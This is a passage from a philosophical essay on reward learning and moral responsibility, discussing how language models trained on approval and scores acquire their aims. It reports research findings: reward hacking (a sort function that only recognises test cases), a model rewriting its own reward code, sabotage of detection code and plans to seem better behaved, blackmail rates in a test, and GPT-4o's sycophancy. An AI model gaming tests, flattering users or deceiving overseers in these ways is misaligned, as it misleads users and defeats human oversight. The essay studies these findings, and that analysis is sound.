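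Humans, like the robot, may have a reward-learning architecture, as the experiments with the two-step task suggest. If such an architecture ruled out responsibility and humans did have one, nobody would be responsible for anything. Anyone who finds that conclusion unbelievable needs a better reason to excuse the robot than the fact that it learns from reward.

The argument also assumes that an agent shaped by reward must aim at reward. Butler's distinction between the person who has a desire and what the desire is for casts doubt on this. Abel and colleagues draw a related distinction in their reply to Nick Bostrom, who argued that a sufficiently intelligent reward learner would tamper with its own reward signal. They answer that an agent whose goal is to observe rewards would do this. An agent that knows its reward function can aim instead at the things the function values, such as people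 having cake. Similarly, a father may have grown fond of his daughter partly because her smiles were rewarding, but he now wants her to be well.

The comparison with humans, however, shows at most that a responsible being *could* have a reward-learning architecture. Rats have one too, and nobody holds them responsible for what they do. Unlike the robot on the bridge, people can also ask whether a rule is a good one and reject a judge's reasons. A reward theorist may say that people acquired these abilities through reward, and that a more capable artificial agent could do the same. But that agent would then be responsible because it had the abilities, however it acquired them. If a psychologist showed that the woman on the bus kept the wallet because she had profited from keeping two earlier ones, its owner could still reasonably blame her, as long as she was able to consider whose money it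 was and act on the answer.

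## Language models trained on approval and scores

A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a page of objections to a judge's reasoning, whereas the robot on the bridge had to accept whatever its judge told it. Some of the model's skill comes from training with rewards. Engineers usually reward answers that people approve of, that fit written principles, or that pass an automatic check, rather than writing a moral reward function by hand.

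### Where the rewards come from

Training starts without any reward. In *pretraining*, engineers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous amount of text. That text includes sermons, court judgments and advice columns, so the model can produce moral verdicts before anyone has rewarded it for one. In the next step, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, according to an OpenAI passage that Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

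Reward usually comes after that. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, the *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores a and b, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to about 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only determines how those weights change, and the language model doesn't receive it as something to read or enjoy.

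This procedure can make a model almost always give an answer that people only slightly prefer. Suppose that people who ask about a mediocre poem prefer a flattering answer to an honest one in 60% of comparisons. The flattering answer's score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Engineers normally add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. If these are the only two possible answers, full training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, that is about 58, so a model that began by giving each answer half the time will flatter people 98% of the time, even though they preferred honesty in 40% of comparisons.

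Written principles can replace most of the human choices. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using principles such as avoiding harm. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and the researchers trained the reward model on those choices. For programming and mathematics, engineers often don't need such comparisons. They run the model's code on a few tests, or check its final answer against the known one, and score it 1 or 0.

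### A perfect score for the wrong program

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that puts names in alphabetical order, and three tests check the result. The model writes a function that recognises the three test lists and returns the expected answers. The function gets a perfect score but cannot sort names, which is the ability the tests were meant to measure. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of scoring.

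A model trained on approval and scores may come to aim at passing tests, satisfying whoever is checking, or obtaining reward, or it may have picked up a trick that it repeats in situations that look similar. An "aim" here need only be a result that the model's choices keep producing when circumstances change, not a conscious wish.

Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built puzzles that let them check both whether a model passed the tests and whether its mathematics was correct. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples they imitated contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced once reinforcement learning began, became more common, and spread to other kinds of task. In this case, the rewards strengthened a habit that the model had already learned by imitation.

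*Reward hacking* is also hard to train away. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that it is a structural result of training capable models on an imperfect score, and that better exploration or better crediting of past actions may not fix it. That seems right about the score, because if cheating scores higher than honest work, a method that is better at finding reward will find the cheating sooner, as happened with the learning programs that paced about collecting praise from their trainers. But it doesn't follow that the model cares about the score.

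### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks the word "reward" is misleading and suggests "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at that moment, so each press strengthens its tendency to notice trash and carry it to a bin. Later the robot may learn that the button changes how it thinks. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because the earlier rewards strengthened its handling of trash. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons instead of putting trash in bins.

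Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Training favours whichever agents get the most reward, but these need not be reward optimizers, because an agent that pursues something that always accompanies reward gets just as much. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours heading for red objects as much as seeking reward. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people mostly want other things.

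Turner later limited the essay to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, which include some common ways of training language models. Even for these methods, his argument is easiest to accept when reward always matches success at the task, and in practice the two sometimes differ. Ajeya Cotra made the main opposing argument the same summer as Turner's essay, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Raters make mistakes, and if they misjudge 5% of answers, a model that always gives the right answer gets approval 95% of the time, while one that correctly predicts the raters' judgements can get it every time. Training reinforces whatever gets more approval, so over many tasks it should favour the model that predicts what will score well.

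This is a strong reply, though it assumes that the model already has some tendency to think about scores, which training can then strengthen. Turner conceded in December 2025 that he had underestimated this possibility. Unlike a robot that knows nothing about reward when its training begins, a language model has read about it in pretraining. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, while still predicting that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. He also denies that cheating on tests refutes him, because a model can look for any solution that passes the tests without valuing the resulting score.

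The small amount of direct evidence fits his view better than the opposing one. For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in fewer than 50 of roughly 33,000 trials. But a model can act for the sake of reward without changing the code that calculates it, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

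If Turner is right, a reductionist can explain how approval might have produced people's concern for fairness without claiming that approval is what they care about. But then knowing how someone was rewarded isn't enough to know what they learned, because two learners could earn the same rewards for the same acts and develop different concerns.

### Cheating with permission

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra documents or through instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in training Claude, choosing tasks whose tests they knew a model could fool.

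The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in situations where there were no tests to pass, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It cooperated with people who had malicious purposes. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its reasoning included a plan to appear better behaved than it was.

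Further training on human preferences only partly helped. When the researchers used ordinary conversations for that training, the model learned to give approved answers in conversation but continued to misbehave when it worked on tasks as an agent.

The researchers then changed one line in the instructions for the programming tasks to tell the model that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic compared this to party games such as Mafia, where players lie to each other without becoming dishonest people.

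Taylor, Chua and colleagues had already found in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) that training a model on small, harmless cheats could have wider effects. They collected about a thousand examples in which a user sets a task, explains how they will grade it, and receives an answer that exploits the grading, such as an essay stuffed with the words the user plans to count. After training to imitate these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred less knowledgeable graders when it could choose. It also gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 12% of a set of unrelated questions, including fantasies of ruling as a dictator. Training on similar examples without the cheating had no such effect. The model only imitated text and was never rewarded for cheating, so reward isn't necessary for this kind of spread.

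The Anthropic experiment matters more for a theory of reward, because the model did earn rewards and the researchers varied the description of what it was doing. Some caution is warranted because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, picked tasks where cheating would work, and said they didn't consider the resulting models dangerous. But the knowledge and the tasks were the same whether or not cheating was allowed, so they don't explain the difference in results.

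### Why one line changed the lesson

Under the simple learning rule, if every successful cheat earns a reward of 1, the value of cheating rises towards 1 whether or not the instructions allow it. A learner that stored only this value would end up the same in both cases. What the model learned evidently depended on more than how often cheating was rewarded.

Associations learned in pretraining could explain why cheating without permission made the model worse, even if the model never judged the cheating to be wrong. In human writing, people who cheat against the rules are more likely to lie and to wish others harm, while people who bend the rules with permission are not. Training a model to cheat without permission may therefore move it towards imitating a dishonest character. On this reading, reward changed the model's conduct, but the moral judgements recorded in human writing determined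 what kind of character that conduct implied.

A reward theorist can explain this more simply by treating the instructions as part of the situation the model responds to. If reward strengthens a habit of cheating when the instructions allow it, the habit has no reason to appear when that permission is missing. A rat can similarly learn to press a lever only when a light is on, presumably without regarding the light as permission.

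Two groups published papers called *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025 that help to test this explanation. The idea is that asking for bad behaviour during training protects against it later, as a vaccine protects against disease. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, not reward. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on several kinds of bad example, including those from *School of Reward Hacks*, after adding an instruction to each one. Training on the examples alone made models misbehave widely. Adding the instruction made this much rarer, but the models still showed the narrow habit they had been imitating, even when the researchers later removed the instruction. So not everything the models had learned depended on the instruction being present.

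The content of the instruction mattered too. For models that imitated code with security flaws, an instruction that described the flaws worked, and so did a more general one. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention flaws had no effect, though it would have been an equally good cue for producing such code.

But these results are also awkward for the moral reading, because the general instruction that worked was "You are a malicious, evil assistant," which doesn't give a model permission to do anything. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works because it makes the bad examples less surprising. A model told that it is evil is already more likely to produce flawed code, so it needs to change less to imitate the examples. If Anthropic's line about cheating worked in the same way, it worked because it explained the cheating, and the excuse it gave may have been incidental.

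Other findings support this less moral interpretation. Tan and colleagues produced some broad misbehaviour by training a model only on odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The evil-assistant instruction reduced that too. They also used the method on traits with no moral content. A model trained on answers in Spanish and in capital letters learned to do both, but when trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English, often in capitals.

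One experiment shows how earlier learning affects later lessons. The researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob". This instruction discouraged the general habit of speaking Spanish about as well as one that named the language. A similar instruction about Alice, who spoke in capitals, worked less well.

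Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had comparable results with smaller models. They trained one model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating. Instructing it during training to rate such reviews higher made it rely less on that false clue once the instruction was removed. Another model learned to agree with users who had always solved their arithmetic problems correctly, and several instructions made it less likely to agree with users who were wrong. However, the method was sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

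Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the instructions brought out no cheating before training but still reduced it afterwards. This doesn't fit the surprise explanation very neatly. The researchers attribute it to the model not yet having learned to follow instructions.

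These experiments count against any theory on which a learner's moral outlook depends only on which acts earned reward, though none of them shows that a language model makes moral judgements. A reductionist can add descriptions of the acts to the theory, but a description such as "cheating" is useful only to a learner that already connects it with other things, and the models learned those connections from human writing. The evaluation came from outside the experiment's rewards, as it did with the ratings that participants gave to the endings of the 13 dilemmas.

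### Training on reasons

If the description of an act affects what a model learns, explaining why an answer is good should teach it more than approval alone. Anthropic has moved in this direction. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company replaced its earlier list of principles with a document meant to teach Claude how to think and not just what to do.

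Later in 2026, Anthropic compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why*. It found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. The best results came from teaching a model to explain why some actions were better than others, or from richer descriptions of Claude's character. Stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped, although they looked nothing like the tests.

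Clauday's news digest *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* describes one test in which a model could blackmail someone, and initially did so 22% of the time. Training on good responses without ethical deliberation reduced the rate to 15%, while including the deliberation in the same responses reduced it to 3%. According to the digest, training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas helped as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

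In a related method called *model spec midtraining*, Anthropic researchers had a model read many invented documents about a *model spec*, a developer's written account of how the model should behave, before it learned from demonstrations. They reasoned that a demonstration fits too many principles to show which one is intended. If a model politely declines to help with a forged reference, it might be learning to be honest, to avoid legal trouble, or to refuse requests about employment. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained this way kept to their intended values significantly better, even in situations their training hadn't covered.

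The researchers say informally that they want a model to do "the right thing for the right reasons." The results don't quite establish that. When an answer comes with a reason, the model can learn which features matter, such as whether someone is being deceived, and therefore which other cases are similar. The robot had the same advantage when the moral judge told it *why* it should have rescued the swimmer. A model could do very well on the tests by using this information to predict which answers its trainers want. A well-explained bad principle would presumably also generalize further than a list of bad answers alone, since the method doesn't depend on the reasons being good.

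Much of this training consists of imitating or predicting text, so the improvements can't be credited to reward in the narrow sense. That makes the comparison more interesting for a reduction of process. Both sets of responses in the blackmail experiment showed conduct the trainers approved of. The difference between them was an argument, which a theory that represents approval as a number can't capture.

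### The update that flattered people

Giving approval too much weight can make a language model sycophantic. This happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

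OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. It thought that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The results of its standard tests and a small trial with users looked good, and the company released the model even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

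OpenAI had a written standard to compare with the score. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's model spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. He concluded that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

Adler may be right, but a model can flatter people without having a goal of pleasing them. If agreeable answers had earned more reward, the model could have become agreeable as Turner's robot became tidy, without representing anyone's approval. Hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune reported that a hacker had compared the instructions before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have encouraged the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists both the training and the instructions among the company's planned corrections.

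The episode matters to moral judgement because people ask these models for moral verdicts. Suppose the woman from the bus tells a flattering model that she kept the cash because she was short of money, and it assures her that anyone would have done the same. The wallet's owner then describes the loss, and the same model agrees that it was a despicable theft. Both users press the thumbs-up button, so the model is rewarded for two incompatible verdicts on one act, and approval has not taught it to judge the act itself.

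People flatter their friends too, and a person who does so may still have a private opinion about the theft. If the model's answer changes with every listener, its defender must explain what would count as its private opinion. But the woman and the owner told the model different stories, and a fair-minded judge might also be kinder to someone who had explained her circumstances. In a better test, the model would get the same full account both times, and only the person asking would change.

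### What conduct can reveal about a motive

Researchers can learn something about a model's aims by separating good work from the reward that usually goes with it. If a model works carefully when tests check its code and carelessly when they don't, it is probably not aiming at good code. The models in *School of Reward Hacks* preferred ignorant graders, which is similar evidence, because a model aiming to do the task well would have had no reason to avoid an expert.

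Evidence from less controlled settings is harder to interpret. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident that July had been preoccupied with how their evaluation scored them. An agent may attend to its score because it values a high score, because it thinks the score defines the task, or because it is trying to find out what the people who set the task want.

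The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not be enough to tell the motives apart. A model that writes "this will get a high score" has at least represented the score, but the sentence could describe a goal or a sign that the work is finished. Training may also have rewarded some kinds of written reasoning over others, so a model that writes about honesty may have learned that such passages precede approved answers.

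Adam Smith's case of groundless praise suggests a different test. Suppose a user thanks a model for finding a mistake that a colleague found. A model that produced whatever pleased the listener would accept the thanks. If the model being tested corrects the user instead, it isn't simply seeking that user's approval. However, people who rate answers tend to reward candour, so corrections like this may have earned approval during training.

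The researchers could make the test harder by telling the model that this user dislikes corrections and gives them low ratings. If the model still corrects the user, it can't be seeking that user's approval. The flattering version of GPT-4o might well have failed this test. But a model that passes might do so because it cares about deserving thanks, because it has a fixed habit of correcting errors, or because it answers as if a better-informed rater were reading.
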